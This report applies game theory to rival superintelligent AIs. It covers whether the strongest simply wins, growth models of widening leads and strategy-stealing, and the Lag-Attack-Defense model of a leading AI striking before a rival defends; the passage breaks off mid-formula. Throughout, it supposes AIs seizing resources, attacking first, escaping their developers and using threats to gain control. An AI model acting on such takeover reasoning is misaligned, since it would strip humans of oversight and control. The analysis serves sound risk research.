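# Competition between superintelligent AIs: a strategic game, or does the strongest simply win?

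## What would make competition between AIs a game?

A superintelligence is an AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Several companies are working towards superintelligence, so more than one such system may come to exist, and the systems may have different goals. People who study AI risk disagree about what would happen between them. Some think each system's best move would depend on what the others do, as it does among armed states or large firms. Others think the largest or earliest system would win outright whatever the rest do, which this report calls swamping.

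The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask a closely related question, which they call the polarity problem. A unipolar outcome leaves one system in control, while a multipolar outcome leaves several that can still affect one another. Polarity describes only how many systems remain at the end. A single controller could emerge from a long strategic contest, and several systems could remain because none could reach the others.

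### The single controller and the many

Some writers call the single-controller picture AI monotheism and the many-AIs picture AI polytheism. Early work on AI risk usually assumed monotheism, in which the first system capable of rapid self-improvement pulls away from its rivals, disables them before they catch up, and stays in control. This requires what Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that an AI with far-reaching plans gains by removing any agent strong enough to block those plans, so the first such AI has reason to attack as soon as it can. They tentatively argue that the attack would probably come before a rival had its defences ready. They would prefer a world of several AIs, because they think humans are less likely to lose all influence in it.

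Other people find the single controller reassuring. Ramez Naam's *Two AI Futures to Choose From* describes a "Singleton" future, in which trustworthy people build one extremely powerful and well-designed system, and a "Plural" future, in which almost everyone has access to powerful AI and safety comes from checks and balances. Naam favours the plural one. The economist Robin Hanson had earlier imagined an economy of large numbers of emulated human minds. In *Agentic AI and the Next Intelligence Explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) reject the image of one giant mind. They argue that if AI follows the pattern of earlier major evolutionary transitions, it will be plural, social and entangled with humans. That analogy gives some reason to expect many systems, but much less reason to think the strongest could not override the rest.

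*Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes the narrower objection that very advanced AI might defeat anyone who had only today's systems but still fail to defeat a rival only slightly behind. If so, being first is not enough to win, and what the follower does may matter.

### The parts of a game

*An introduction to game theory* (Osborne, 2002) defines a strategic game as a set of players, a set of actions for each player, and each player's preferences over the possible combinations of actions. Payoffs are numbers that represent those preferences. Information is what a player knows when it chooses. Econlib, an online economics reference, distinguishes players who move in sequence, aware of earlier moves, from players who act at the same time without knowing each other's moves.

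A best reply is the action with the highest payoff for a player, given what the others do. A dominant action is better than the alternatives whatever the others do. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of actions in which no player can do better by changing only its own action. In a zero-sum game, whatever one side gains, the other loses.

Osborne models an arms race between two countries in two ways. In the first, a Prisoner's Dilemma, each country most wants to be the only one with bombs. Each does better by building them whatever the other does, so both build, and both end up worse off than if neither had. In the second, arming costs a country more than it is worth if the other is unarmed. Each country then does best by matching the other, so the game has two Nash equilibria, one in which neither arms and one in which both do.

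*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) finds this second pattern between human authorities and an AGI, an AI with roughly human-level general abilities. The humans choose whether to trust or to strike first, and the AGI chooses whether to cooperate or to fight. In one equilibrium both sides attack, and in the other neither does. Which one occurs depends on what each side expects the other to do, so knowing only which side is stronger is not enough to predict it.

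Two AIs with different goals need not be in a zero-sum game. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1960) treats pure conflict as a special case, found in wars of extermination and hardly anywhere else. In most conflicts, there are some outcomes that both sides want to avoid, and winning means gaining by one's own values, which may not require the other side's ruin. If two AIs want the same factories for different purposes, both lose if the factories are destroyed.

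### A test for strategy

Osborne's definition of a game covers even a contest in which one side takes everything whatever the other does, because there are still two players, each with a list of actions and a set of preferences. Schelling's definition of a game of strategy, as opposed to one of skill or chance, is stricter because it requires that each player's best action depend on what the others do. A workable test for rival AIs combines the two definitions and counts their competition as strategic when a change in the weaker side's choice changes the stronger side's best reply or the final division of what is at stake.

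The test mentions the division because of cases like the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player there has a dominant action, so nothing one does can change the other's best reply. But each player's choice still matters a good deal to the other's payoff. In Osborne's version, a player who informs gets a payoff of 3 if the other stays quiet and 1 if the other informs too.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* entry illustrates what makes a situation a game with the example of kicking something down a hill. Someone kicking a rock needs to know its mass and the slope, but someone kicking a person must also consider that the person may dodge or hit back, unless the person is unconscious or tied up. Believers in swamping hold, in effect, that the weaker AI is like the tied-up person, with interests but no means of acting on them.

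A much weaker player can still affect what the stronger player should do. In another example from the encyclopedia, a fugitive must cross a river by one of three bridges. One is safe, one carries a 10% risk of death from falling rocks, and one a 20% risk from cobras. With nobody in pursuit, the fugitive should take the safe bridge. But if an armed pursuer is on the far bank and can catch the fugitive only by waiting at the right bridge, any bridge the fugitive has good reason to choose is one where the pursuer has good reason to wait. The fugitive could not win a fight, but the best place for the pursuer to wait still depends on which bridge the fugitive chooses.

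Strategy can also disappear when there are many players. According to the encyclopedia, a monopolist whose customers are all too small to have leverage only needs to calculate the most profitable price. Under perfect competition, each firm can take the others' behavior as given. A world of countless small AIs might work the same way, so knowing whether there are many AIs or a single controller is not enough to tell whether there would be a game.

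Some of the mathematics behind the single-controller picture includes no rival. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models one agent in a universe divided into regions. Each region's next state depends on its present state and the agent's action there, and the agent picks the plan that leads to the final state it values most. The paper shows that such an agent will tend to seize resources when this yields at least as much as it uses up, unless its goals give it a specific reason to hold back. But no region contains another agent that chooses how to respond, so a capable opponent would need a different model. Benson-Tilsen and Soares add that rational agents will trade and cooperate as long as this brings in more than force would. Whether cooperation brings in more can depend on the other side.

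### A prize of 100

Suppose two AIs, a leader and a follower, compete for a prize worth 100. The leader can attack or share the prize 60/40. In the first case, called swamping, the leader can seize the whole prize without losing anything. Attacking then brings it 100 and sharing brings it 60, whatever the follower does, so attacking is its dominant strategy.

Now suppose the follower can arm. A fight against an armed follower destroys 40 and leaves 60, which the leader wins with probability 0.7. Attacking then gives the leader 0.7 × 60 = 42 on average, while sharing gives it 60, so the leader shares. The follower also prefers sharing, since fighting would give it only 0.3 × 60 = 18 on average. The table lists the leader's payoff first and assumes for now that arming itself doesn't reduce the follower's payoff.

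| | Follower unarmed | Follower armed |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader attacks** | 100, 0 | 42, 18 |
| **Leader shares** | 60, 40 | 60, 40 |

The follower's choice of column changes the leader's best reply, which meets the test. If each side picks a single action and sticks to it, the follower arms and the leader shares in the only Nash equilibrium.

The second case is a game because the numbers are different, not because either AI is cleverer than in the first. The leader does better by attacking an armed follower than by accepting the 60/40 split only if its chance of winning, multiplied by what survives the fight, is more than 60. With a 0.7 chance of winning, the leader stops attacking once a fight would destroy more than about 14. If a fight would destroy 40, even a leader that is 99% sure of winning can expect only 59.4 from attacking, slightly less than it gets by sharing, so a very lopsided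 contest can still be strategic.

If a fight destroys only 10, attacking is worth 63 and the leader attacks whether or not the follower has armed. Arming is still worthwhile, because it raises the follower's expected share from nothing to 27. Here the follower's choice leaves the leader's best reply alone and changes the division. (A 70/30 split would suit both sides better than that fight, if they could agree on it.)

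The outcome also depends on what the leader knows. In the earlier example, a fight destroys 40. Suppose the follower must also give up 5 to arm. If the leader can see whether the follower has armed before it decides, the follower arms and ends up with 35 instead of nothing. If the leader can't see, no fixed pair of choices is stable. When the leader is certain to share, the follower has a reason to stay unarmed and save the 5. But if the follower is unarmed, the leader has a reason to attack, and the prospect of attack gives the follower a reason to arm. The example also assumes that both sides keep to the split they make, and a leader that expects to grow stronger may have little reason to do so.

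*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) gives the lead a similar role. It models two states that each decide whether to race towards superintelligence or pause, with the size of the gap between them as an explicit variable. The frontrunner may be able to pause from a position of strength, while the laggard is tempted to cut corners on safety to close the gap. The lead changes each state's incentives, but both still have a choice.

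### Lopsided, predictable, or beyond influence

Arguments for swamping often treat three claims as one: that one side will win nearly everything, that the outcome is predictable, and that no choice matters. In chess, the first two can be true without the third. Benson-Tilsen and Soares point out that a person playing against a program with enormous computing power cannot predict its next move but can predict with great confidence who will win. Yet the program's best move depends on the person's last one, and a program that ignored its opponent's moves would lose its advantage. The game therefore meets the test for strategy, even though nothing the weaker player does is likely to change the result.

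In other cases too, some of the claims are true and others false. Two evenly matched AIs that fight until one holds everything will produce a lopsided outcome that nobody could have predicted. The outcome between the leader and the armed follower is predictable, but the follower keeps 40. A side that is sure to lose may still be able to decide how many resources the winner has to use, or how much of the prize survives. Of the cases above, only the seizure that uses up no resources makes all three claims true.

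A losing AI might be able to threaten damage, or offer to concede early in return for a share of what is at stake. Chess is a poor guide to this possibility because it is zero-sum and its rules give the losing player nothing to bargain with.

### What a game model takes for granted

In *A course in game theory*, Osborne and Rubinstein (1994) name two basic assumptions of the theory: that decision-makers pursue well-defined objectives, and that they take account of what they know or expect about others' behaviour. Applied to AIs, these assumptions give four requirements, any of which might fail.

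The model needs separate players. Osborne and Rubinstein allow a group that makes decisions together to count as one player, so a million copies of an AI could be one player if they decided together. It is unclear whether rival AIs would stay separate. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* assumes two players on the grounds that very few actors have the required computing infrastructure and talent. But its players are states, and a model of states may not apply well to AIs that act for themselves.

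The AIs' goals have to be stable. Payoffs represent each player's goals, and those goals may change if an AI rewrites itself during the contest.

The players also have to know which actions are available, as they do in chess. A superintelligence might find a form of attack that its rival had never thought of, and a follower that had armed against every known attack would then be no better off than an unarmed one. This seems a serious reason to think the strongest would simply win. But a leader that does not know what its rival can do cannot be sure of attacking without suffering losses.

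Finally, each player needs beliefs about its rival. In Osborne's account of Nash equilibrium, players form correct beliefs through long experience of playing the game against many different opponents. Superintelligences would have no such experience in their first serious conflict. They might instead use each other's goals and rationality to predict what the other will do. *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (Pacuit and Roy, 2025) surveys research on how assumptions about players' goals and rationality affect their choices. Osborne warns that in many games this kind of reasoning leads to a different conclusion from Nash equilibrium. A contest between AIs could therefore qualify as a strategic game and still have an outcome that Nash equilibrium does not predict, especially if it happens only once.

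## Does a lead between AIs widen or close?

In the example of the prize worth 100, the leader had a 70% chance of winning a fight, but that chance would soon change if the AIs were still improving. If the leader is pulling away, a follower that could hurt it today may be harmless in a year. The leader's best chance is now if the follower is catching up. Much of the disagreement about swamping is therefore about whether a small lead grows into an overwhelming one before rivals close the gap.

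### From a head start to a singleton

Bostrom made the best-known case for a single winner in *Superintelligence* (2014). He defines a decisive strategic advantage as technological and other strengths sufficient for "complete world domination". An AI with that advantage could become a singleton, a single decision-maker in control of the whole world. The usual route to such an advantage is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI builds a more capable version of itself, which then does the same. If each round is quick enough, a project that starts this process a few months before its rivals could be far more capable than they are by the time they start.

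An advantage has to be very large to be decisive. Mateusz, in a post written at the research organisation Convergence Analysis, points out that the US was much more powerful than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq but failed in all three. The people of North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal, have stone-age technology but have violently resisted most attempts at contact. These cases are weaker evidence about AIs than they seem, because Mateusz asks whether a state could impose its will by morally acceptable means. Outsiders' restraint probably protects the Sentinelese more than their weapons do, and an AI might not show such restraint.

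Before Bostrom's book came out, Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued about whether a single AI would win. Their debate began in late 2008, and they held a live version at Jane Street Capital in June 2011, according to *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Yudkowsky used "foom" to mean a sudden jump in one AI's abilities. He expected the jump to take weeks or hours and to produce something "way the hell smarter than anything else around", as quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*. Such an AI could quickly develop technology that would take humans decades.

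Hanson doubted that the jump would happen in one place. He thought progress comes from many small improvements by many people and organisations, who copy and build on each other's work. AI as a whole could then improve very quickly without any one system leaving the others behind. The outcome depends a lot on whether one large AI discovers more than several smaller ones of the same total size. It might, since separate projects often repeat each other's research. But if discoveries spread quickly, the smaller systems benefit from them too.

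Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, disagreed with Yudkowsky about how fast AI would take off. *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism* traces their dispute to Christiano's 2018 post *Takeoff speeds*, which explains why many of the main arguments for a sudden takeoff did not convince him. In the gradual takeoff described in Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, people could test systems slightly below human level, and governments would have time to react. Apart from a few big actors, such as the US and Chinese governments, no single agent would matter as much as the usual political and economic competition.

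Gradual progress can still end with one AI holding nearly everything if its lead keeps growing relative to what its rivals have. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, cites Daniel Kokotajlo's 2019 argument that a decisive advantage could emerge even if technology improves continuously.

### Three kinds of growth

A simple equation shows when that happens. Let C be an AI's capability, measured by something like the amount of useful research it can do in a month. Suppose capability grows at the rate

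dC/dt = k × C^b

where k is a constant and b sets how strongly present capability speeds up further progress. The follower obeys the same equation but with a lag, the time by which its development trails the leader's. It reaches every level of capability that much later. An AI that starts out smaller fits the same description, because it is at an earlier point on the same curve.

When b is less than 1, the ratio between the two systems' capabilities shrinks towards 1. For example, if b is one half, capability grows with the square of time. With a four-month lag, a leader that has been growing for 8 months is at 64 while the follower is at 16, a ratio of 4. After 40 months, the leader is at 1,600 and the follower at 1,296, a ratio of only 1.23. The difference between them has grown from 48 to 304, but it is a shrinking share of each system's capability.

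When b equals 1, growth is exponential and the ratio never changes. Its size is 2 to the power of the lag divided by the doubling time, so the same four-month lag can mean very different things:

| Time for capability to double | Doublings in four months | Leader's capability relative to follower's |
|---|---|---|
| Four months | 1 | 2 times |
| One month | 4 | 16 times |
| One week | About 17.3 | About 160,000 times |

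When b is greater than 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and the ratio grows without limit. If b is 2, the leader's capability in the equation becomes infinite at a definite date, and the ratio is 1 plus the lag divided by the time left before that date. With a four-month lag, the leader is 1.33 times as capable as the follower a year before the date, 5 times a month before, and about 18 times a week before.

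In all three cases, the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's depends on how many times the leader's capability has doubled over the length of the lag. If doubling times fall, a follower can stay exactly four months behind and still become much weaker relative to the leader.

Physical limits would eventually end the growth. If both AIs approach the same limit, the follower reaches it four months after the leader, and the ratio between them falls back to 1. The leader's advantage would then be temporary, and the outcome would depend on whether it could disable its rival before the rival caught up.

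The equation also depends on how one measures capability. Using the logarithm of C turns exponential growth into a straight line and makes the two AIs seem to converge. Claims that a lead is widening or closing therefore mean little unless they specify what the lead is in. Research output per month is a reasonable measure for studying self-improvement, but an AI that does 16 times as much research is not necessarily 16 times as strong in a fight.

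### What a runaway would need

A lead of a few months can become overwhelming only if the returns to self-improvement are high enough. If each improvement makes the next one much harder to find, b is below 1 and the follower gains on the leader in relative terms. An AI with diminishing returns could still win if it got far ahead of everyone else before slowing down, but this would be harder.

Even with high returns, a short lead doesn't become a large gap in capability if each round of improvement is slow. Suppose each round multiplies capability by 1.5. If a round takes four months, a four-month lead equals one round, and the leader is 1.5 times as capable as the follower. If a round takes two weeks, the same lead equals almost nine rounds, and the ratio is about 34. But if each two-week round adds only 5%, the ratio is again about 1.5. The gap is therefore large only if capability doubles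 in much less time than the length of the lead.

Early proponents of a sudden takeoff often assumed that an AI would think about as fast as a computer chip runs, at billions of steps a second, so a round might take seconds or hours. Large language models, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, are much slower because each step of their reasoning takes an enormous number of chip operations. Training a successor has also commonly taken three to six months. At that pace, a company four months ahead has time for about one round before its rival reaches the level it started from.

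An AI might improve faster by rewriting the software around a trained model instead of retraining the model, or by learning new skills as it works, as people do. It isn't clear how much either would help. Attempts to make people better at thinking in general have had disappointing results, but an AI may be easier to change than a brain.

Physical inputs also cause delay. Sytsma estimates that semiconductor plants take 2.5 to 6.5 years to build and data centres 1.25 to 5.5 years. A new chip design doesn't help its inventor until someone makes the chips. But this delay also protects a leader that already has more hardware than its rivals, since they cannot quickly build more.

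The evidence on returns is indirect. Under the known scaling laws, each equal reduction in a language model's prediction error requires multiplying the resources spent on training, which suggests diminishing returns. But a small reduction in error might make a model much more useful for research, so the scaling laws are weaker evidence about b than they first appear. Faster AI progress would not be conclusive either, because spending on AI has also grown quickly. Showing that AIs are speeding up their own development would require separating their contribution from the effect of more money, chips and people. Mateusz adds that nobody knows what conditions recursive self-improvement needs or where it would stop.

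### Copying, trade and reinvestment

The equation treats each AI as growing on its own, but real competitors also learn from each other and trade. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) studies how learning and trade affect the growth of countries. Its starting model applies the b = 2 case to national output. In that model, if every country grew in isolation, the largest would eventually produce more than 99% of world output without attacking anyone.

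Trade changes this, because countries that trade with each other grow as a single unit. To outgrow a trading bloc of everyone else, the US would need to start with more than half of world output, and it has about 25%. Forethought thinks a lead in AI could raise that share to about 70%, by analogy with Britain's rise during the industrial revolution. The US and its allies together already have more than half. The same reasoning would apply to AIs that depend on each other for chips, energy or manufactured goods. An AI that could make everything it needed would be much better able to extend its lead.

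A leading country might fail to outgrow the rest of the world because other countries could copy its technology, and Forethought finds this objection the most convincing. Copying a discovery is often much easier than making one, which helped Japan and China grow faster than the US for long periods in the 20th century. To prevent copying, the leader would have to stop spies and hackers and keep its own companies from selling products that foreigners could take apart. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leader could outgrow the world only through a large, coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading.

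A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* thinks copying would become much harder once AIs do the research. No human employee would know the important secrets, no human spy could join a company staffed by AIs, and an AI further into its self-improvement would be harder to hack. This reply seems strong if the leader's AIs are loyal and its software is secure. It also means the history of human industries, where workers change jobs and talk to each other, may be a poor guide to how fast a follower could catch up.

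Sytsma's model puts copying and self-reinforcement in the same equations. It follows two blocs and the gaps between them in technology, in the use they make of AI, and in hardware. Each gap is the logarithm of a ratio. The technology gap changes at the rate

dx/dt = φ + λx + βz

where x is the gap in the quality of the two blocs' AI and z is the gap in how widely they use it. The term φ is a temporary head start. When λ is negative, copying closes the technology gap, and when it is positive, better AI makes further progress easier. The number β measures how much a bloc learns from using AI. A similar equation for z includes a term ρx, because better AI is worth using more widely, and a term that slows the leader's expansion when it runs short of hardware.

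A lead can grow in this model even when copying works well. In one of Sytsma's scenarios, the two gaps would each shrink at 20% a year if nothing else affected them. But β and ρ are both 0.9, so each gap grows at 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, or 70% a year, if the two gaps are equal, the head start has faded, and hardware is not a constraint. At that rate, a gap doubles in about a year. Because the gaps are logarithms, doubling one means squaring the ratio behind it. A leader whose AI is twice as good as its rival's would have AI four times as good a year later and 16 times as good a year after that. This doesn't require any AI to improve itself directly, because the leader learns from using its AI, improves it, and then uses it more.

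Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with different values for these numbers and found that some leads disappeared while others grew without limit. The simulations don't show how likely either result is, because Sytsma chose the values at random from wide ranges. The most extreme value of λ, 0.5, also relies on guesses. Sytsma starts from an estimate that AI software now doubles in effectiveness about every six months. He then supposes that automated research makes progress four times as fast, that half of the gain counts towards general technology, and that a quarter of the speed-up survives copying. If copying were complete, the leader would gain no lasting advantage from automated research.

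In the model, a follower can change the outcome much more by acting while the gap is small than by waiting. Once an AI's self-improvement is widening the gap, acting has little effect. So a contest could begin as a strategic game and later become one that the strongest AI simply wins, and the follower's most important choices would come before it is obviously losing.

### How large can one organisation grow?

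Large companies have advantages that should let them keep growing, such as spreading fixed costs over more customers. But they also become harder to coordinate, as Wei Dai points out in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019). Managers pursue their own interests, employees hide information, and companies spend money on monitoring them. These costs grow faster than the number of people, so companies tend to stop growing at a certain size. Dai thinks a company staffed by copies of one AI, all loyal to the same boss, would avoid almost all the costs that come from people wanting different things.

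Suppose each worker produces 1 unit, a company has fixed costs of 10 units, and each worker loses 0.001 units to coordination for every worker in the company. The most efficient company has 100 workers. Each has 0.8 units left after losing 0.1 to fixed costs and 0.1 to coordination. If coordination costs fall by a factor of 100, the most efficient size rises to 1,000 workers, with 0.98 units left per worker. Without coordination costs, a larger company is always more efficient.

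Dai infers that if only efficiency mattered, copies of a single AI might as well run the whole economy. A country that put all its productive resources under one AI could then outcompete countries that refused. This would remove one of the main reasons to expect many organisations to survive.

The AIs could all reorganise in the same way, so one wouldn't necessarily defeat the others. If many countries had similarly capable AIs, each could put a single system in charge and none would gain much on the rest. In the example without coordination costs, a company with 10,000 workers keeps 0.999 units per worker and one with 1,000 keeps 0.99, so being ten times larger improves efficiency by only about 1%. Other benefits of size could be much greater, such as network effects, where a product becomes more useful as more people use it. Dai's argument is strongest for an AI that already has a lead,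 because removing coordination costs removes a limit on how far that lead can grow.

### Keeping a proportional share

*The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) gives a reason to expect a lead to stay about the same. Suppose humans control 99% of the world's resources and an AI with different goals controls 1%. If the humans divide into 99 equal groups and each group copies whatever the AI does to gain influence, then by symmetry each should end up with about as much influence as the AI, so humans would keep about 99%. Christiano credits the argument to Jessica Taylor.

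The strategy-stealing assumption is that for any plan an AI could use to gain long-run influence, a group of humans of similar size has a comparable plan that gains them a similar amount of flexible influence, meaning they can decide later what to use it for. If this holds for all players, each unit of resources brings in about the same return whoever owns it, so each player's share stays roughly where it started.

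Copying a rival's methods protects the larger side more than the smaller one. Christiano notes that a majority can copy a minority's methods, but the reverse is not always possible. If two AIs hold 60% and 40% of the world's resources, the first can imitate the second with part of what it has, but the second may not have enough chips for a project that needs half the world's supply.

The argument also requires both sides to have the same options from the start, so it works better for two AIs that differ in size than for two that differ in timing. In a duel, for example, copying the plan of shooting first is useless once the other person has fired.

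Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail, and regards the difficulty of giving AIs human goals as the most important. Some of the others apply equally to two AIs. An AI with 1% of the resources might threaten to destroy the world unless it gets half, and an AI that wants the world to survive cannot credibly make the same threat. An AI that doesn't mind a risk of total destruction can also use dangerous technologies that a more careful rival would avoid.

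Dai also objected in the comments on Christiano's post that strategy-stealing is better described as a goal than an assumption, since people would have to make it true and that might be hard. He added that gaining influence might be a poor substitute for acting at once if some important decisions can't wait. His main worry is that an AI that defers to humans would inherit their mistakes, and that people can't copy a strategy too complicated for them to understand. Christiano replied that he had in mind an AI following broad instructions, such as gaining influence for its user to direct later. Dai answered that Christiano seemed to mean narrow instructions when arguing that the AI would be safe and broad ones when arguing that it would be competitive. Christiano then explained that the narrow designs Dai had cited were only steps in training. He said the AI that people finally used would learn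 from an even smarter AI, which would know as much as any rival about which resources were worth having.

Two AIs acting for themselves would mostly avoid this problem, since neither would have to wait for a human to understand its plans. But copying would still work best when one side's gain is the other's loss, and most conflicts are not like that. Suppose A and B each value winning at 3. If B wins, A still gets 2, but if A wins, B gets nothing. If both lose, neither gets anything. A moves first and can surrender, press a button that gives it a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance that both lose, or pass the same choice to B. If both pass, each has a 50% chance of winning.

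If A passes, B will press the button, because it expects 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 from pressing and only 1.5 from passing. A would then expect 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. A would expect 1.8 from pressing the button itself, but it gets 2 by surrendering, so it surrenders and B wins without either of them taking the risk. Knowing only their resources would not be enough to predict this outcome. The two have the same button and the same odds, but B wins because A cares more about avoiding disaster, and A gains nothing by copying B's willingness to take the risk.

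### Evidence from the current race

So far, leads between AI companies seem to have narrowed more than widened. OpenAI once seemed years ahead, but several companies now compete closely with it. Forethought gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose developers copied and improved on American training methods. When OpenAI announced its o1 model, it included a graph showing how performance rose with the computation used to answer a question. Forethought thinks the announcement alone made similar systems much easier to build. When a company sells access to a model, rivals can also train their own models on its answers.

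A close race between AI companies is limited evidence against a later runaway. We would expect a close race before a runaway too, because companies that believe the winner will take everything have good reason to compete hard. People have also done much of the research so far, and a lead among human researchers may close in ways that a lead among AIs would not.

The lag between companies can also matter more without getting longer. Sytsma reports an estimate by Eth and Davidson (2025) that automating AI research would make software progress three to six times as fast, which could cut the doubling time from six months to one or two. Counting only software progress, a four-month lag is a gap of about 1.6 times when the doubling time is six months, but it would be 4 times at two months and 16 times at one month. Someone who checked only whether the follower was still four months behind would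 miss the change. A company's report that its AIs write most of its code wouldn't be enough to show it either, because more code doesn't always mean faster discoveries.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney doesn't think there is a particular level of AI that would guarantee victory for the US or China if it got there a week earlier, because the outcome depends on the size of the gap. A small lead could grow rapidly once one side automates AI research. But a large gap may never appear if progress is fairly slow, or if the follower can keep stealing the leader's models well into the period of automated research.

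### A company's lead and an AI's lead

Even if we could reliably measure the gap between companies' models, we would not know how far apart two autonomous AIs are. A test measures roughly what one copy of a model can do, but what an AI can do in the world also depends on how many copies it runs, what hardware it controls and what people let it do. In Sytsma's model, the quality of AI and the extent of its use contribute equally to output, so a bloc whose AI is twice as good but adds half as much usable labour has no net advantage. Delaney likewise notes that China might be unable to compete even if it had the same models as the US, because it has less computing power.

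Many copies of one company's model may not act as a single player. They work for different customers on different tasks, and some may work against each other. An AI acting on its own gains the company's lead only if enough copies pursue the same goal and can use the company's hardware for it. An AI that the company controls closely might have less freedom to act than a weaker AI that has escaped from a rival company.

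Copying can affect a lead between companies differently from a lead between AIs. If a company steals a rival's model, the gap between the companies shrinks at once. But the stolen copy may have the same goals as the original, in which case both companies now have an AI pursuing those goals, and the leading AI has no new competitor. If the follower instead learns the leader's methods and trains its own model, that model could end up just as capable and have quite different goals.

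## Can the leader strike before a rival can defend itself?

A lead only helps in a fight if the leader can use it in time. An AI that is four months ahead could disable its rival today, or it might need half a year to prepare, which could give the rival time to protect itself. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein formalized this race in their Lag-Attack-Defense model, which they posted as a draft for comment.

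### The Lag-Attack-Defense model

The model converts everything into time. An AI's takeoff begins when the AI comes into existence. It ends when the AI is pursuing its goals on its own and has become able to plan and carry out an attack or a defence. The model uses four quantities:

- Takeoff time (TT) is how long takeoff lasts.
- Lag time (LT) is the time between the start of the leader's takeoff and the start of the follower's.
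- Attack time (AT) is how long an AI needs after takeoff to plan and carry out an attack.
- Defence time (DT) is how long an AI needs after takeoff to plan and carry out a defence.

An attack is anything that permanently disempowers a rival that has not completed its defence. Intelligence, computing power and other resources matter only because they affect how long an AI takes to attack or defend. For example, an AI without internet access would take longer to do both.

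Counting from the start of the leader's takeoff, the leader can attack after TT + AT. The follower starts later, so its defence is ready after LT + TT + DT. The leader wins outright if

TT + AT < LT + TT + DT

Takeoff time appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves

AT < LT + DT

For example, suppose the lag is 60 days, the attack time is 6 days and the defence time is 3 days. If takeoff lasts 100 days, the leader attacks on day 106 and the follower's defence would be ready on day 163. If takeoff lasts 10 days, those dates become day 16 and day 73. In both cases, the attack comes 57 days before the follower's defence would be ready.

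This condition favours the attacker. If attacking and defending take equally long, any lag is enough for the leader to win. The follower survives only if defending is quicker than attacking by more than the lag. For example, a follower four months behind survives only if attacking takes more than four months longer than defending.

Speed also matters, even when it changes equally for both sides. In one of the draft's examples, an attack takes 100 days, a defence takes 50 and the lag is 51, so the leader wins by one day. If a resource shortage made both attack and defence take 50% longer, the attack would take 150 days and the follower would be safe after 126. If both AIs instead worked ten times faster but the lag stayed at 51 days, the attack would take 10 days and the follower would need 56.

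Takeoff time cancels out only because the model assumes it is the same for both AIs. If safety requirements slowed the leader's takeoff by 50 days, the follower's lag would in effect shrink by 50 days. The shape of takeoff might also matter. In Bostrom's example, two projects are six months apart, and each takes nine months to reach a crossover point and three more to reach strong superintelligence. The leader therefore becomes strongly superintelligent three months before the follower reaches the crossover. Bostrom thinks this would give the leader a decisive strategic advantage. In the model, this capability gap makes no difference, because a completed defence always works, however capable the attacker is. That assumption seems a serious weakness if capability can grow as sharply as some of the growth equations in the previous section allow.

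The basic model assumes that there are two AIs and that both know which is ahead. The leader can attack but not defend, the follower can defend but not attack, and each acts as soon as it can. An attack succeeds if and only if the follower has not finished its defence. There is only one round, neither AI knows what the other has chosen, and they cannot avoid the fight by bargaining.

### How likely is a single winner?

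Nobody knows these times, but rough estimates still give a probability that the leader wins. The leader is certain to win if defending takes longer than attacking, or if the lag is longer than the attack. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine someone who expects a lag of months and attacks and defences that take days. That person might put 92% on at least one of the two conditions holding. This is a minimum for the leader's chance of winning, because the leader can also win some of the other 8% of cases, where the attack takes longer than the lag and longer than the defence. For example, a 10-day attack succeeds if the lag is 6 days and the defence takes 5, since the rival needs 11 days in total.

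For a more exact answer, they treat each time as a normally distributed quantity, with an average and a standard deviation (SD) that measures how uncertain it is. They give two examples:

| Lag | Attack time | Defence time | Chance of a single winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (SD 3) | 6 (SD 1) | 3 (SD 1) | Nearly 1 |
| 15 (SD 3) | 30 (SD 3) | 3 (SD 1) | About 0.003 |

In the long-lag example, the leader has 57 days to spare on average. In the short-lag example, the follower's defence is ready an average of 12 days before the attack. If the three times vary independently, the standard deviation of that gap is √(9 + 9 + 1), or about 4.4 days. The leader wins only if the gap is at least about 2.75 standard deviations below its average, which has a probability of about 0.003.

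These examples show how the model works and are not forecasts. The 0.003 chance of a single winner assumes that we know the lag and the attack time to within a few days. If the standard deviation of each were 10 days instead of 3, that chance would rise to about 0.2. Real uncertainty about superintelligent attacks is surely much greater.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively think that both conditions that guarantee a win for the leader are fairly likely to hold. They rely partly on cybersecurity research, which suggests that attackers have the advantage when both sides invest little. They expect the lag to be shorter if many projects are building advanced AI, and longer if progress comes in unpredictable jumps.

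The follower is probably less helpless than in the model, where its defence starts only after takeoff. Companies already protect their data centres, and Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest that engineers could give an AI a head start on its defence by finding and fixing flaws in advance. In the long-lag example, the follower would be protected if this work saved it more than 57 days. But the work has to withstand a superintelligent attacker, and people may be unable to check beforehand whether it will.

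### Letting the AIs choose

In a later version of the model, the leader attacks only if it expects to gain by attacking. Let p be its estimate of the chance that an attack would succeed, V the value of a successful attack, F the value of a failed one and N the value of not attacking. The leader attacks if

p × V + (1 − p) × F > N

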